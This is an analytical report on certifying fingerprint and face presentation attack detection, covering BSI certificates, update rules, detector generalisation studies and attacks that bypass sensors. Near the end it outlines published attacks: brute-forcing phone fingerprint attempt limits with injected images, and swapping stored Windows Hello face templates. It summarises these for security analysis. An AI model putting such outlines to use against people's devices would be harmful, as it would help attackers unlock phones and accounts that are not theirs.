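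A phone that successfully completes every prescribed activity would normally pass, but the Common Criteria instructions allow the evaluator to fail it by specifically justifying why those activities were not sufficient for that product. A working fake from the public literature would seem to be a strong justification. Still, the evaluator has to argue for an exception, whereas a listed fake with the same success rate would fail the phone automatically.

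## What has been certified, and what happens when the product changes

A Common Criteria certificate covers named versions of a product, but attackers keep improving their fakes and manufacturers keep changing their software. Fingerprint readers with German certificates show the effects of both kinds of change over several years. From 2013 to 2023, BSI issued at least five certificates for attack detection in fingerprint readers. They cover three product lines from two manufacturers, and none covers recognition.

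### The German certificates

The first certificate went to the MorphoSmart Optic 301 (MSO 301), a reader from the French company Safran Morpho. Morpho announced that it was the first company to obtain Common Criteria certification for fingerprint spoof detection (Lamandé, 2013, *Morpho Receives Common Criteria Certification for Fake Finger Detection*). The other four went to the German company DERMALOG. Two are for the ZF1 and F1, which use the same technology in different casings, and two are for the LF10, which captures up to four fingers at once.

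| Product | Issued | Valid until |
|---|---|---|
| MSO 301 | 31 January 2013 | No date printed |
| ZF1/F1 | 20 August 2018 | 20 August 2023 |
| LF10 | 17 March 2020 | 16 March 2025 |
| LF10, re-certified | 3 March 2023 | 2 March 2028 |
| ZF1/F1, re-certified | 21 December 2023 | 20 December 2028 |

By their printed dates, only the two certificates from 2023 were still valid in December 2026. Both are for conformance to profile 0062, a 2009 BSI profile that does not require a vulnerability analysis, although BSI had published its newer modular profile two years before they were issued.

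Government purchasing probably accounts for much of the demand. According to Biometric Update's *Dermalog tenprint biometric scanner certified for presentation attack detection by German government*, BSI's standard for government applications has covered one- and two-print readers since 2018. In 2020 BSI extended it to tenprint readers, which capture the four fingers of each hand and then both thumbs. DERMALOG's *First tenprint scanner to receive BSI security certification* (2020) describes the LF10 as the first tenprint reader to meet the standard.

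BSI has also issued newer certificates for scanners from the company HID, including one for attack detection that is valid until September 2029, according to Euro Security's *HID fingerprint scanners receive BSI certification*. These certificates cover individual "function modules" and probably belong to a separate BSI scheme for technical guidelines, so the count of five excludes them.

Few people and organisations are involved. TÜV Informationstechnik, the company that wrote profile 0062, evaluated the MSO 301 and all the DERMALOG products that BSI certified in 2020 and 2023. Nils Tekampe was lead author on BEAT's 2014 paper on rating attacks and co-wrote the LF10's security target. This overlap probably makes the evaluations consistent with one another, but it doesn't show whether a second laboratory would reach the same verdicts.

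### What the LF10 certificate covers

In its report on the LF10's re-certification, BSI (2023) lists two variants of the sensor and four software components, each with its full version number. The detector, for example, is version 1.6.8.2227. Customers can check the software versions with a built-in function and the sensor's part number on a sticker.

DERMALOG's *Security Target Fingerprint PAD Kit LF10* (2022) describes how the reader works. The sensor illuminates the finger with near-infrared, red and green light and records a set of images. One software component scores how likely the images are to show an attack. Another compares the score with a threshold and gives a yes or no answer. BSI certified the product only with the threshold set to 50.

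BSI doesn't state in the report whether this score comes from a learned component or hand-written rules. The same is true of the MSO 301's detector, which analyses the finger's electrical impedance, measured through electrodes. So these reports don't establish that BSI has certified a learned detector, though the LF10's may well be one.

A customer can leave the certified configuration by changing a single setting. The LF10 has three detection modes, and the 2023 certificate covers only modes 1 and 3. The 2020 certificate covered only mode 0. A customer who updated to the newly certified software but stayed in mode 0 would have certified components in an uncertified configuration. The reader can also capture rolled fingerprints, for which the user rolls the finger from side to side. DERMALOG designed rolled capture for supervised use, and it doesn't enforce attack detection.

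The certificate also excludes enrolment, recognition, the PC and its operating system. The customer's system has to control access to the settings, protect the data in transit and in storage, and provide reliable time stamps for the logs. BSI also assumes that administrators are trained and trustworthy, that someone protects the reader physically, and that the biometric system calls the detector. If the software at a passport office never called the detector, the certified reader would not protect against fakes.

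A certificate can cover just one function of a device. The MSO 301 can store up to 5,000 users and match fingers against them, but BSI (2013) certified only its fake-finger detection, and only at the "High" security level.

### What the tests establish

BSI publishes the number of fakes in its reports, so readers can judge how strong the evidence is. The figures for the LF10's first certificate are from BSI (2020).

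| Certificate | Developer's artefacts | Presentations of each | Evaluator's artefacts | Evaluator's presentations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSO 301, 2013 | 142 | 10 | 51 | 535 |
| LF10, 2020 | 145 | At least 20 | 65 | Over 1,350 |
| LF10, 2023 | 104 in each of two modes | At least 10 | 56 in each mode | Over 1,900 |
| ZF1/F1, 2023 | 104 | At least 20 | 65 | Over 2,400 |

No fake got past the detector in any of the developers' tests. The evaluators repeated DERMALOG's other tests, but made their own fakes rather than repeat the tests with fakes. BSI states that all the evaluator's fakes also failed against the MSO 301, but for the DERMALOG readers it states only that the product passed. Because the profile sets no numerical limit, the readers might have passed even if a fake had occasionally succeeded.

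The reports contain no error rates, but the counts allow a rough estimate. In 2023 DERMALOG made at least 1,040 presentations to the LF10 in each mode, ten per artefact. Presentations of the same artefact are hardly independent. If each artefact either always works or never does, the sample size is 104, and the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the share of fakes accepted at about 3%. If all the presentations were independent, the bound would be about 0.3%. Even the 3% bound is much stronger evidence than BIO-iTC's test provides with nine artefacts, although most of the evidence comes from the developer.

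The estimate applies only to fakes like those in BSI's toolbox. The evaluations for all three DERMALOG certificates from 2020 and 2023 used the toolbox's February 2017 version, which will be 11 years old when the LF10's current certificate expires. Profile 0062 doesn't require the evaluator to look for newer fakes. BIO-iTC also fixes its toolbox version, but normally only when an evaluation starts.

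BSI also doesn't publish a false alarm rate, so a buyer can't tell from the report how often the LF10 rejects genuine fingers at the certified threshold. A government office with long queues would need to measure this itself.

### Changes that need no new test

Common Criteria handles product updates through assurance continuity, a procedure for extending a certificate's result to a changed version. Without it, every bug fix would end a product's certified status. The developer writes an impact analysis report describing the changes, their effect on security and the updated evidence. If the certification body agrees that the change is minor, it publishes a short maintenance report as an addendum to the original certification report. A major change requires a re-evaluation, in which the laboratory tests the new version but can reuse earlier results that still apply.

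The LF10 has been through both procedures:

| Component | Certified, March 2020 | Maintained, October 2020 | Re-certified, March 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor part number | 8004-0009-00 | 8004-0009-00 | 8004-0009-00 or 8004-0003-05 |
| Scanner software | 1.3.8.1935 | 1.6.0.2019 | 1.12.5.2228 |
| Detector | 1.3.3.1925 | 1.3.3.1925 | 1.6.8.2227 |
| Segmentation | 1.14.0.1919 | 1.17.1.2012 | 1.20.2.2210 |
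| Audit log | 1.1.3.1827 | 1.1.3.1827 | 1.1.3.1827 |
| New tests with fakes | Yes | No | Yes |

The October 2020 update made the reader more stable and improved how it works with DERMALOG's development kit. In the maintenance report, BSI (2020) rates the change as minor and concludes that it has no effect on assurance. BSI adds that it did not reassess the product's resistance to attacks, so customers have to rely on the assurance statement from March.

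The detector's version number stayed the same, which makes this conclusion plausible. But the update changed the segmentation software, which cuts an image of four fingers into four separate images. If the detector analyses these separate images, a slightly different cut changes its input. A learned detector can be sensitive to such differences, and checking that its own file is unchanged does not rule them out. DERMALOG's impact analysis may have addressed this, but it is confidential.

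The same question arises more clearly for the ZF1/F1. The maintenance report from BSI (2019) covers three changes: a new location for configuration files, a fix for a USB bug, and better capture of small fingerprints. BSI rated the changes as minor overall, and the detector again kept its version number. The detector presumably now receives images of small fingerprints that the reader used to discard or record badly. That change might well be minor for ordinary software, because an engineer can read how the code handles a small image, but the direct way to find out how a learned detector handles small fakes is to present some to the new version.

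### When the detector itself changes

DERMALOG changed the detector before the LF10's re-certification in 2023. BSI calls the software changes "minor software improvements". The company also added a sensor powered through its USB cable. The tests with fakes covered both sensors, each in both certified modes.

BSI's reasoning is easier to follow in its December 2023 report on the ZF1/F1. DERMALOG applied for re-certification mainly because the old certificate had expired. According to BSI (2023), the company had made no specific changes but had improved the product's performance over the years, which had altered all the software files. BSI therefore assumed that the changes might affect the security functions, and the developer and the evaluator both retested the reader with fakes.

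In these four cases, BSI accepted maintenance when the detector's version number was unchanged and required new tests with fakes when it had changed. BSI doesn't present this as a general rule, and none of the four reports mentions retraining or model weights. Still, the reasoning about the ZF1/F1 applies to a retrained detector. If an unspecified performance improvement is enough reason to assume a possible effect on security, new weights should be too.

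Treating new weights as a major change makes technical sense. After an ordinary bug fix, an evaluator can compare the old and new source code and often show that the rest of the program behaves as before. Retraining can alter every weight, and comparing the old and new weights gives an evaluator little information about which fakes the detector will now miss. Suppose a detector misses 4% of the fakes of each of four species, and after retraining it misses 1% of three species and 9% of the fourth. The developer could honestly report that the average miss rate fell from 4% to 3%, but an attacker who uses the fourth species now succeeds more than twice as often.

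The argument for a lighter procedure is that most of the evaluation doesn't depend on the weights. The evaluator can reuse the earlier work on the design documents, the delivery process and the audit log, and BSI allowed such reuse in both re-certifications. The main remaining work is the test with fakes. For the LF10, the evaluator made over 1,900 presentations, which is a lot of manual work but far less than a full evaluation.

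The paperwork adds further delay. The LF10's certificate came ten weeks after the laboratory completed its evaluation, and the ZF1/F1's came after five months. Customers who wanted to remain covered by the certificate had to keep the original detector for three years on the LF10 and for more than five on the ZF1/F1.

A version number is also an unreliable way to identify a learned component. In the LF10 report, BSI identifies a help file by its SHA-256 hash, a value computed from the file's exact contents, but identifies the detector only by name and version. If a manufacturer delivered new weights as a separate data file, the detector's behaviour could change while the program's version number stayed the same. A certificate would identify a learned detector more precisely if it included a hash of the weights.

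### Expiry and new attacks

A product can also become less resistant to attack without changing, because attackers learn new methods. The MSO 301's report already warned that the certificate confirms assurance only at the date of certification, and recommended reassessing the product regularly, for example every year. The certificate had no expiry date, however. BSI has since limited certificates to five years so that nobody can use one indefinitely as attack methods develop. The EU regulation behind the EUCC also normally limits certificates to five years, and requires holders to analyse the impact of newly discovered vulnerabilities.

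Maintenance doesn't extend a certificate's validity. sec-certs' *DERMALOG Fingerprint PAD Kit LF10*, an entry in a public database of certificates, lists the October 2020 update under the original certificate, which kept its expiry date of March 2025. The re-certification in March 2023 didn't change that date either, so for two years DERMALOG had valid certificates for two versions of the LF10 with different detectors.

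The ZF1/F1 reader had the opposite problem. It had passed its new tests but had no valid certificate for four months. Its first certificate ran until 20 August 2023, according to sec-certs. The laboratory had finished the re-evaluation a month earlier, but BSI didn't issue the new certificate until 21 December. The new certificate lists the hardware part numbers from 2018 and omits those BSI added through maintenance in 2019, so a customer with the 2019 hardware would have to ask whether it is still covered.

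Five years is a long time for a detector to stay the same, and BSI places some of the responsibility on the certificate's owner and on customers. The owner must report any vulnerability to BSI immediately, whoever discovers it. Customers should decide how soon they need a reassessment and request it from the owner.

A certificate is least helpful to customers just after a new attack appears. Suppose someone publishes a fake that beats the certified detector, and the manufacturer releases a retrained version within a month. The old version is certified but vulnerable to a known attack. The new one is probably safer against that attack, but no laboratory has checked whether it has become worse against others. BSI sensibly advises customers to use certified updates where they exist. Otherwise, it advises them to ask for re-certification and meanwhile decide, as part of their own risk management,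 whether to install the uncertified version or take other precautions.

DERMALOG probably can't renew its current certificates on the same terms, because the EUCC, which has replaced the national schemes, requires the vulnerability analysis component (AVA_VAN) that profile 0062 leaves out. To obtain an EUCC certificate in 2028, the LF10 would presumably need that analysis, which would fill the largest gap in the present evidence.

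### Templates that change after certification

A phone evaluated with the BIO-iTC module, unlike the German readers, stores templates within the certified boundary, and these templates can change while the software stays the same. Some phones update the owner's template after successful unlocks, which is called template adaptation. This helps the phone keep recognising an owner who grows a beard or whose fingertips roughen from work.

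Adaptation lowers the false non-match rate over time, but it can also make the phone easier for someone else to unlock. Suppose the owner's brother resembles him closely enough to unlock the phone once in 50 tries. If the phone adds features from the brother's face to the template after such a match, the brother's chance of success will probably rise. Each further success can move the template closer to his face. A careful design limits this, for example by adapting only after a very high match score or after the owner has entered the PIN.

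A test that compares fresh samples with newly enrolled templates will not reveal such drift. Reporting the time since enrolment, as BIO-iTC requires, doesn't solve this, because a template can be old without having adapted through months of daily use on a phone. To measure the effect, testers would have to simulate many unlocks, including a few by strangers or relatives, and then recalculate the error rates.

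Assurance continuity doesn't help with template adaptation either, because it starts when the developer changes the product. When a phone updates a stored template, the developer changes nothing and every version number stays the same. The certificate can still cover adaptation if the evaluator examines the update rules and tests the phone after it has applied them. Without such a test, the certified error rates apply only to the phone as it was at enrolment.

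## How detectors fare against fakes they were not tested on

Most fakes in a certification test are of kinds the developer knew about in advance, but an attacker can use other kinds. Detectors usually do worse against unfamiliar fakes. How much worse depends heavily on the material, the sensor and the detector.

### Leaving one material out

Researchers often simulate the arrival of a new material. They take a collection of genuine and fake fingerprints, remove every fake made from one material, train a detector on the rest and test it on the fakes they removed. They repeat this for each material.

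The clearest results date from 2018 to 2020, so they don't describe current detectors. In *Fingerprint Presentation Attack Detection* (2018), Chugh and Jain used 5,743 genuine images and 4,912 images of fakes in 12 materials, all from one model of reader. They trained 12 versions of a neural network that examines small patches around the minutiae, and set the threshold so that it rejected only 0.2% of genuine fingers.

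The detector caught 97.2% of the fakes when its training data included all 12 materials. It caught 75.2% on average when a fake's material was left out of the training data. In that case, the rates for individual materials ranged from 55% to 97%. Four of the 12 were below 70%, and an attacker would choose one of those.

To explain the differences, Chugh and Jain measured the materials' optical properties, elasticity and moisture, and mapped how a network represented them. Leaving a material out of training hurt its detection most when the network placed it close to real fingers. Other materials were easy to detect even when left out, because the training data included a similar one. Chugh and Jain concluded that six well-chosen materials cover almost the whole range. A short list of materials can therefore protect against fakes made from materials not on it, provided the list is varied.

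The experiment is harsh because BIO-iTC allows a phone to reject its owner up to 5% of the time, and a developer who accepts more false alarms can set a stricter threshold and catch more unfamiliar fakes. But it is also mild, because only the fakes' material was new and the fingerprint reader stayed the same.

In one of several attempts to narrow the gap, Chugh and Jain (2019), in *Fingerprint Spoof Generalization*, created synthetic training images by transferring texture between known materials. Detection of materials left out of training rose from 75.2% to 91.8%, recovering about three-quarters of the loss. The detector still missed roughly three times as many fakes as one trained on every material.

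Another approach is to train a detector only on real fingers and have it reject anything that looks different, so that it doesn't depend on examples of particular fakes. Engelsma and Jain (2019), in *Generalizing Fingerprint Spoof Detector*, found that this beat the best conventional detectors on seven of 12 fake-finger materials.

Better sensors seem to help more. In *On the Generalisation Capabilities of Fingerprint Presentation Attack Detection Methods*, Kolberg, Gomez-Barrero and Busch (2020) used a reader with infrared and laser light and 45 artefact species, leaving one whole group of species out of the training data at a time. Their detector combined two networks, and they chose the combination before these tests. At a false alarm rate of 0.2%, it missed 1.8% of fakes when the training data included every species. When overlays were left out, it caught every opaque one but missed 55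 of 513 transparent ones (11%). In another left-out group, it missed 66 of 327 fakes, all made of one material that can reflect infrared light much as skin does.

*Anomaly Detection with Convolutional Autoencoders for Fingerprint Presentation Attack Detection* (Kolberg, Grimmer and colleagues, 2020) reports an equal error rate of 2.0% for a detector trained only on real fingers and tested with the same kind of reader on 45 species of fake. At the threshold where the two error rates are equal, the detector missed 2% of fakes and rejected 2% of genuine fingers. This is a good result, since every species was new to the detector, but it is only an average.

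In iris research, too, early papers reported near-perfect accuracy. Czajka and Bowyer (2018), in *Presentation Attack Detection for Iris Recognition*, attribute this to idealised tests and note that later work with unfamiliar attacks reported lower accuracy.

### The LivDet competitions

The Fingerprint Liveness Detection Competition (LivDet), which the University of Cagliari helps to run, has tested detectors since 2009. Developers submit software, and the organisers run it on images the developers have not seen. According to Li and Ramachandra's *Deep Learning based Fingerprint Presentation Attack Detection* (2023), the organisers added some unfamiliar materials for fakes to the test in 2015 and used only unfamiliar ones in 2017. The University of Cagliari notes that LivDet is not an official certification of quality.

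#### New materials and new readers in 2023

*LivDet2023* (Micheletto, Casula and colleagues, 2023) describes the 2023 competition, which used images from four fingerprint readers. For two of them, developers received genuine and fake training images, but the test fakes were made of other materials. For the other two, developers received only genuine images and weren't told which readers had produced them. The 17 algorithms missed an average of 14.9% of fakes on the known readers and 39.6% on the unknown ones.

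The second figure reflects both new materials and the developers' lack of any fakes from those readers. The first is closer to what a certified product would face, since its developer knows the sensor, but it combines very different results. Averaging the published rates for conventional fakes gives about 3% on the DERMALOG LF10 and 26% on the other known reader, a Green Bit, although two of the three test materials were the same. How well detectors generalise on one reader may therefore be a poor guide to how well they generalise on another.

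The best algorithm did much better than the average, missing under 5% of fakes on each unknown reader, but it rejected 11% of genuine fingers on one of them. Another detector missed every fake from that reader. When its developer combined it with a matcher, the whole system accepted only 13.7% of the fakes, which is below BIO-iTC's 15% limit for the lowest detection level, even though the detector contributed nothing. The system would still have failed a certification test because it also wrongly matched 3.3% of strangers.

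Micheletto and colleagues also noted a pause in the rise in accuracy that earlier competitions had recorded.

#### A newer kind of fake in 2025

*LivDet2025* (Orrù, Micheletto and colleagues, 2025) reports the latest results. The organisers supplied no training data, so developers had to choose their own and declare it. The test included conventional fakes, which require the finger's owner to cooperate, and fakes made by a newer method from traces left on a phone screen. Only three teams entered detectors for ordinary contact readers: DERMALOG, the company JIIOV and the Brazilian university UNIFESP.

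| Detector | Reader | Genuine fingers rejected | Conventional fakes missed | Newer fakes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DERMALOG | LF10 | 1.8% | 1.2% | 40.3% |
| DERMALOG | Green Bit | 0.9% | 3.3% | 57.5% |
| JIIOV | LF10 | 0.9% | 7.1% | 46.2% |
| JIIOV | Green Bit | 1.8% | 6.6% | 48.8% |
| UNIFESP | LF10 | 13.3% | 8.2% | 13.2% |
| UNIFESP | Green Bit | 2.2% | 15.4% | 28.1% |

In the challenge on detection alone, DERMALOG's detector was excellent against conventional fakes on the company's own reader but missed two in five of the newer ones. Orrù and colleagues report that a DERMALOG detector of the same name missed 96% of all fakes in another challenge, which combined detection with recognition. They don't explain the contradiction. The 96% may reflect a fault in how the software reported its scores, because miss rates for conventional fakes were again low in a third test in the same paper.

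Even with years of experience and its own LF10 training data, DERMALOG built a detector that handled familiar kinds of fake almost perfectly but a newer kind badly. BSI certified the LF10 reader, but this result doesn't show that it accepts the newer fakes, because the organisers tested competition software on stored images, not the certified reader with its own detector version.

A developer that does well in one competition can also do badly in the next. DERMALOG took first and second place for combined accuracy in 2021, according to Biometric Update's *Dermalog claims win in LivDet fingerprint biometrics anti-spoofing competition*. JIIOV's main entry missed 3.5% of the newer kind of fake on the LF10 in 2023, compared with 46% in 2025. Both JIIOV's detector and the organisers' materials changed between those competitions, so the comparison doesn't show why the miss rate rose.

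Unfamiliar conditions can also make a detector reject nearly everyone. In a separate track for fingerprints photographed with a phone, DERMALOG's detector was at least 95% accurate on three phone models. On a fourth model, which was not in its training data, it caught almost all the fakes but rejected 93% of genuine fingers.

#### Pretrained networks

A network trained on a large general collection of images may learn features that generalise better than those learned from fingerprints alone. UNIFESP's entry tests this idea by keeping the weights of pretrained networks fixed and adding a conventional classifier trained on LivDet data from 2017 and earlier.

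The detector with the pretrained network missed the fewest newer fakes on both readers. On the LF10, part of this advantage probably comes from a strict threshold, since the detector also rejected 13% of genuine fingers. On the Green Bit reader, its false alarm rate was close to JIIOV's, and it missed 28% of newer fakes against JIIOV's 49%, but it missed more than twice as many conventional ones. In this one comparison, the pretrained network improved detection of unfamiliar fakes at the expense of familiar ones.

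In *TL-Efficient-SE*, Yanamala, Napoli and Randieri (2025) adapted a pretrained image network to detect fake fingerprints, but they trained and tested it on LivDet data from 2015. Scores on that data don't measure how well the detector would handle fakes developed in the following decade.

### NIST's test of face detectors

For faces, the largest independent test is *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (2023) by Ngan, Grother and Hom of NIST. They ran 82 prototype algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 images and videos of nine types of attack and 21,000 of genuine faces. All the algorithms checked for impersonation, in which an attacker tries to pass as somebody else, and 27 also checked for evasion, in which a person tries not to be recognised.

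NIST chose attacks that were already documented in public, but didn't tell developers which ones. It wanted to encourage broad defences and discourage tuning to particular attacks. Afterwards it named only the three types that several developers could detect well. The table gives the lowest miss rate that any algorithm achieved on still images while rejecting 1% of genuine faces:

| Attack type | Impersonation | Evasion |
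|---|---|---|
| 1, undisclosed | 7% | 13% |
| 2, undisclosed | Not tested | 12% |
| 3, flexible silicone mask | 0% | 5% |
| 4, undisclosed | 13% | 62% |
| 5, undisclosed | Not tested | 0% |
| 6, protective face mask | Not tested | 0% |
| 7, undisclosed | 1.2% | 14% |
| 8, photograph on paper or screen | 0% | 0.9% |
| 8, zoomed in | 0.5% | 6% |
| 9, undisclosed | Not tested | 5.2% |

These are the best results for each type, and no single algorithm achieved all of them. Ngan and colleagues found notable detection ability in only a small percentage of the algorithms. For some attack types, every algorithm had high error rates. To miss no more than 1% of type 4 impersonation attacks, even the best algorithm would have to reject 20% of genuine users.

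In the first row for type 8, the edge of the photograph or tablet and the hands holding it were usually visible. In the second, zooming in removed these clues, and error rates rose for every algorithm, in some cases sharply. Some detectors probably relied more on edges and hands than on signs of paper or a screen. A certification test that always presents a photograph in the same way might not reveal this weakness.

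NIST also found that adding the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms worked better than using the best single algorithm on every type of impersonation attack, and that many algorithms did better with video than with a still image.

The test covered only software that analyses ordinary images, without infrared or depth sensors or any interaction with the user, so a phone with such sensors may do considerably better. The 2023 figures appear to be NIST's latest, because its page on continuing face evaluations lists tracks for recognition, morphed images, image quality and age estimation, but none for attack detection.

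### Differences between demographic groups

A detector can also work less well for some groups than for others, most visibly by rejecting their genuine faces more often. Ngan and colleagues set each algorithm's threshold so that it rejected about 3% of genuine images of white men, and measured the rejection rate at that threshold for other combinations of race and sex. The results varied between algorithms, and no group's genuine images were consistently rejected more often.

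This is mildly reassuring about the technology as a whole, but not about any particular product. If one algorithm rejects more women and another more men, the overall pattern can look neutral even though users of each product experience a difference. The analysis was also preliminary and covered only false alarms, so it doesn't show whether members of some groups are easier to impersonate.

The choice of sensor may reduce such differences. The infrared fingerprint reader in the two Kolberg papers uses wavelengths that all skin types reflect in the same way, according to earlier research on faces. BIO-iTC's test cannot reveal a difference between groups, because the evaluator copies the faces or fingers of only three people.

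### Fakes accepted in the field

People have used fakes successfully outside the laboratory. Chugh and Jain's 2018 paper and their 2019 paper list several cases:

- In March 2013, Brazilian police arrested a doctor who had used silicone fingers to register colleagues as present at a hospital.
- In September 2013, Germany's Chaos Computer Club unlocked the newly released iPhone 5s with a fake based on a photograph of the owner's fingerprint.
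- In July 2016, researchers at Michigan State University unlocked a phone for police in a murder case with a printed copy of a fingerprint.
- In March 2018, Indian police arrested a gang that had used copied fingerprints so that stand-ins could take a police entrance exam.
- In April 2019, the owner of a Samsung Galaxy S10 unlocked it with a 3D-printed copy of his own fingerprint.

Neither paper mentions a certificate for any of these devices. None of the phones could have been certified under BIO-iTC's module at the time, because the group didn't release version 1.0 until May 2020. These cases therefore don't show that certification failed. They also can't provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many attempts failed or went unnoticed.

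Whether a certified phone would have to resist such an attack depends on how the evaluator rates it. The Galaxy S10 attack is borderline. If the evaluator counted a 3D printer as standard equipment, the attack could easily score below 10 points, and even a phone certified at the lowest detection level would have to resist it. If the printer counted as specialised equipment, the attack would score at least 10, and a phone at that level would not have to resist it. The owner's demonstration would also not be a valid test under ISO/IEC 30107-3, because he was enrolled in the phone.

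If somebody beat the LF10 reader with a kind of fake that is not in BSI's 2017 toolbox, the certificate would not cover that attack.

### What a published list does to detectors

The evidence on unfamiliar fakes supports two views of BIO-iTC's toolbox. The critical view is that a published list encourages developers to train on the listed artefacts and neglect others. The drop from 97% to 75% in Chugh and Jain's experiment shows how much a test on familiar materials can overstate protection against unfamiliar ones. NIST kept its attack types secret for this reason, and the University of Cagliari says it will not share the LivDet 2025 data publicly.

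One argument for a public, growing list is that it makes attacks harder. Once a fake is on the list, every developer who claims attack detection has to deal with it, and attackers have to find another. Chugh and Jain's results with six representative materials suggest that well-chosen additions also protect against similar fakes. A secret list would give developers less help in closing known gaps. But attackers also refine their techniques from year to year, as Micheletto, Orrù and colleagues (2022) observe in *Review of the Fingerprint Liveness Detection (LivDet) Competition Series*.

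Both views are probably partly right. A list can make known attacks useless but leave a detector weak against a new method. The important questions are how quickly protection against unlisted fakes improves as the list grows, and how much effort an attacker needs to find a new fake that works.

If BIO-iTC added several species of fake fingerprint to its toolbox, a laboratory could take phones certified under the previous version and, without changing their software, test them with both the old and the new species. If the phones accepted 3% of the old fakes and 30% of the new ones, that would suggest that the detectors had been tuned to the listed species. Similar rates for both would suggest that the detectors had learned to recognize fakes more generally.

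This comparison would be somewhat biased against the phones, because a species is more likely to reach the list if it has already beaten a detector. The laboratory would therefore also need a hidden set of fakes, kept unpublished and unchanged between versions of the toolbox. If newer phones improved on the listed species but not on the hidden set, the critical view would be right. If they improved on both, the reason might be the list or a general improvement in detectors. BIO-iTC revises the face and fingerprint toolboxes at different times, so a jump in fingerprint results just after a fingerprint update, with no jump for faces, would suggest that the list was the reason.

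Much of the data for the first comparison may already exist. Evaluators count how often each artefact unlocks each phone, and certification bodies could publish those counts by toolbox version without naming the products. The hidden set would need new funding and a laboratory willing to keep it secret for years.

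## Attacks that bypass the sensor or the certified boundary

Tests with artefacts provide no evidence about an attacker who bypasses the camera by feeding video directly into the system, replaces the owner's stored template, or gets around the limit on failed attempts. Common Criteria evaluations do cover some of these attacks, mostly through requirements on the phone that surrounds the biometric system.

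### Points of attack

ISO/IEC 30107-1 contains a standard diagram of a biometric system with nine points of attack. According to the ISO/IEC working draft *Information technology — Biometrics — Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), the ISO/IEC 30107 standards deal only with point 1, the presentation to the sensor. At point 2, the captured sample travels from the sensor to the software that extracts its features. Substituting another sample there is an injection attack. Other points lie deeper in the system.

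The table shows where the main attacks on a phone fit in, and the protection that BIO-iTC specifies in its 2026 draft:

| Place | Example of an attack | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | A fake finger or face | Attack detection, which is optional |
| Path from sensor to processor | An injected image or video | Isolation from the main operating system |
| Stored templates | The attacker's template in place of the owner's | Encryption, and changes only after a password |
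| Comparison and decision | A false "match" result | Processing in an isolated area |
| Counter of failed attempts | Thousands of guesses | A limit and enforced delays |

A higher level of attack detection, even PAD-L3, improves only the first row.

### What the phone has to protect

Most of the other protection depends on the phone. Its maker has to provide an isolated area that the main operating system can't read, either a special mode of the main processor or a separate chip. All software that handles unencrypted biometric data has to run there, and the rest of the phone may receive only the result. The biometric system must encrypt templates inside this area before storing them, even if the phone already encrypts its whole storage.

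The laboratory evaluates the isolated area and the attempt limit under the protection profile for mobile devices, not under the biometric module. Standard 19792 (ISO/IEC, 2025) similarly leaves databases and communication channels to other parts of a security evaluation.

This division of labour is sensible because evaluators have long experience with isolation and encryption and can check both from design documents, which they can't do for a learned matcher. However, an attack could be missed by both sets of requirements.

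For example, BIO-iTC requires the phone to isolate the sensor's data path from the main operating system, which stops a malicious app from reading or replacing fingerprint images. The requirement doesn't call for encryption or mention a thief who opens the phone and connects equipment to the wires. A note elsewhere in the module extends the phone's general protection against tampering to the sensor hardware, so a strict evaluator could object to an unprotected link, but a developer could read the text as permitting one.

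### Getting around the attempt limit

The attempt limit matters as much as the error rate. Samsung (2019), in its security target for Galaxy phones on Android 9, claims a false accept rate of 1 in 10,000 for fingerprints. In the certified configuration, an attacker has at most ten biometric attempts before the phone erases itself. Samsung therefore calculates the chance of a break-in as

1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰ ≈ 0.001, or 1 in 1,000.

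The same formula gives 9.5% for 1,000 attempts, 63% for 10,000, and more than 99% for 50,000. Samsung counts only the password in its calculation for one mode that has no limit on fingerprint attempts. In this mode, a user can be required to give both a fingerprint and a password to open the phone's separate work area.

Chen and He (2023), in *BrutePrint*, tested whether ten phones enforced their limits on fingerprint attempts. Flaws in how the phones handled failed attempts allowed unlimited attempts on all eight Android and HarmonyOS phones, and 15 instead of five on the two iPhones. On the eight phones, the researchers could also replace the fingerprint image on its way from the sensor to the processor. This failed on the iPhones because Apple was the only manufacturer that encrypted the link.

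Together the two weaknesses let an attacker with a collection of other people's fingerprints try them one after another, without making a fake finger. The attacker needs the phone for some hours and a purpose-built device that costs about $15. For six of the phones, Chen and He calculated that the attack would take on average 2.9 to 13.9 hours to succeed if the owner had enrolled one finger, and 0.7 to 2.8 hours if the owner had enrolled the maximum number.

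These times are estimates from a formula like Samsung's, and Chen and He demonstrated the complete process on only one phone, a OnePlus 7 Pro. The formula also assumes the same false match rate for every owner. If false matches cluster on a few people's templates, most phones would take longer to unlock than the formula predicts, and a few would take much less time.

The OnePlus experiment also shows that attack detection may help little against injection. The phone rejected all 1,000 injected images from a different type of sensor, most likely because of its liveness check. After the researchers adapted the images to look like those from the phone's own sensor, the check rejected none, and the phone unlocked for 71% of those showing the enrolled finger. A detector that looks for traces of silicone or glue will not flag an injected image of a real finger, because the image contains no such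 traces.

#### Whether a certified phone was affected

One of the ten phones was a Galaxy S10+ on Android 9, a model and Android version that Samsung's evaluation included. According to the US validation report on sec-certs, these Galaxy devices met the 2017 mobile device profile. That evaluation predates BIO-iTC's module and used the profile's own biometric requirements.

The result doesn't show that the certified configuration failed. Chen and He don't say that they used it, and they probably didn't, because they list a limit of 50 fingerprint attempts at the lock screen instead of ten. If the certified configuration counted attempts in the same way, it may have had the same flaw. The calculated risk of 1 in 1,000 would then have been wrong, even if the false accept rate was as claimed. The experiment also doesn't contradict Samsung's claim of attack detection for this phone's sensor, since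 nobody presented a fake finger.

Chen and He recommend a separate limit on cancelled attempts and encryption between sensor and processor. They don't report how the manufacturers responded.

### Swapping the stored face

An attacker who can change the templates doesn't need to deceive the sensor. Insinuator's *Windows Hello for Business* (2025), a post by two security researchers, describes such an attack on Microsoft's system for signing in to company networks without a password. The user's face or fingerprint unlocks a key stored on the computer, which then uses the key to prove the user's identity to the company's servers. BSI funded most of the researchers' work.

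The researchers used a computer where two people had enrolled their faces, one of them a local administrator. With administrator rights, they swapped the identities attached to the two templates. The administrator's face then unlocked the other person's account, and vice versa. An attacker could also replace a stored template with their own.

The computer had stored the wrong name next to the right face. Every part that a biometric test covers still worked. The camera captured a live person, the matcher compared the face correctly, and the error rates were the same as before.

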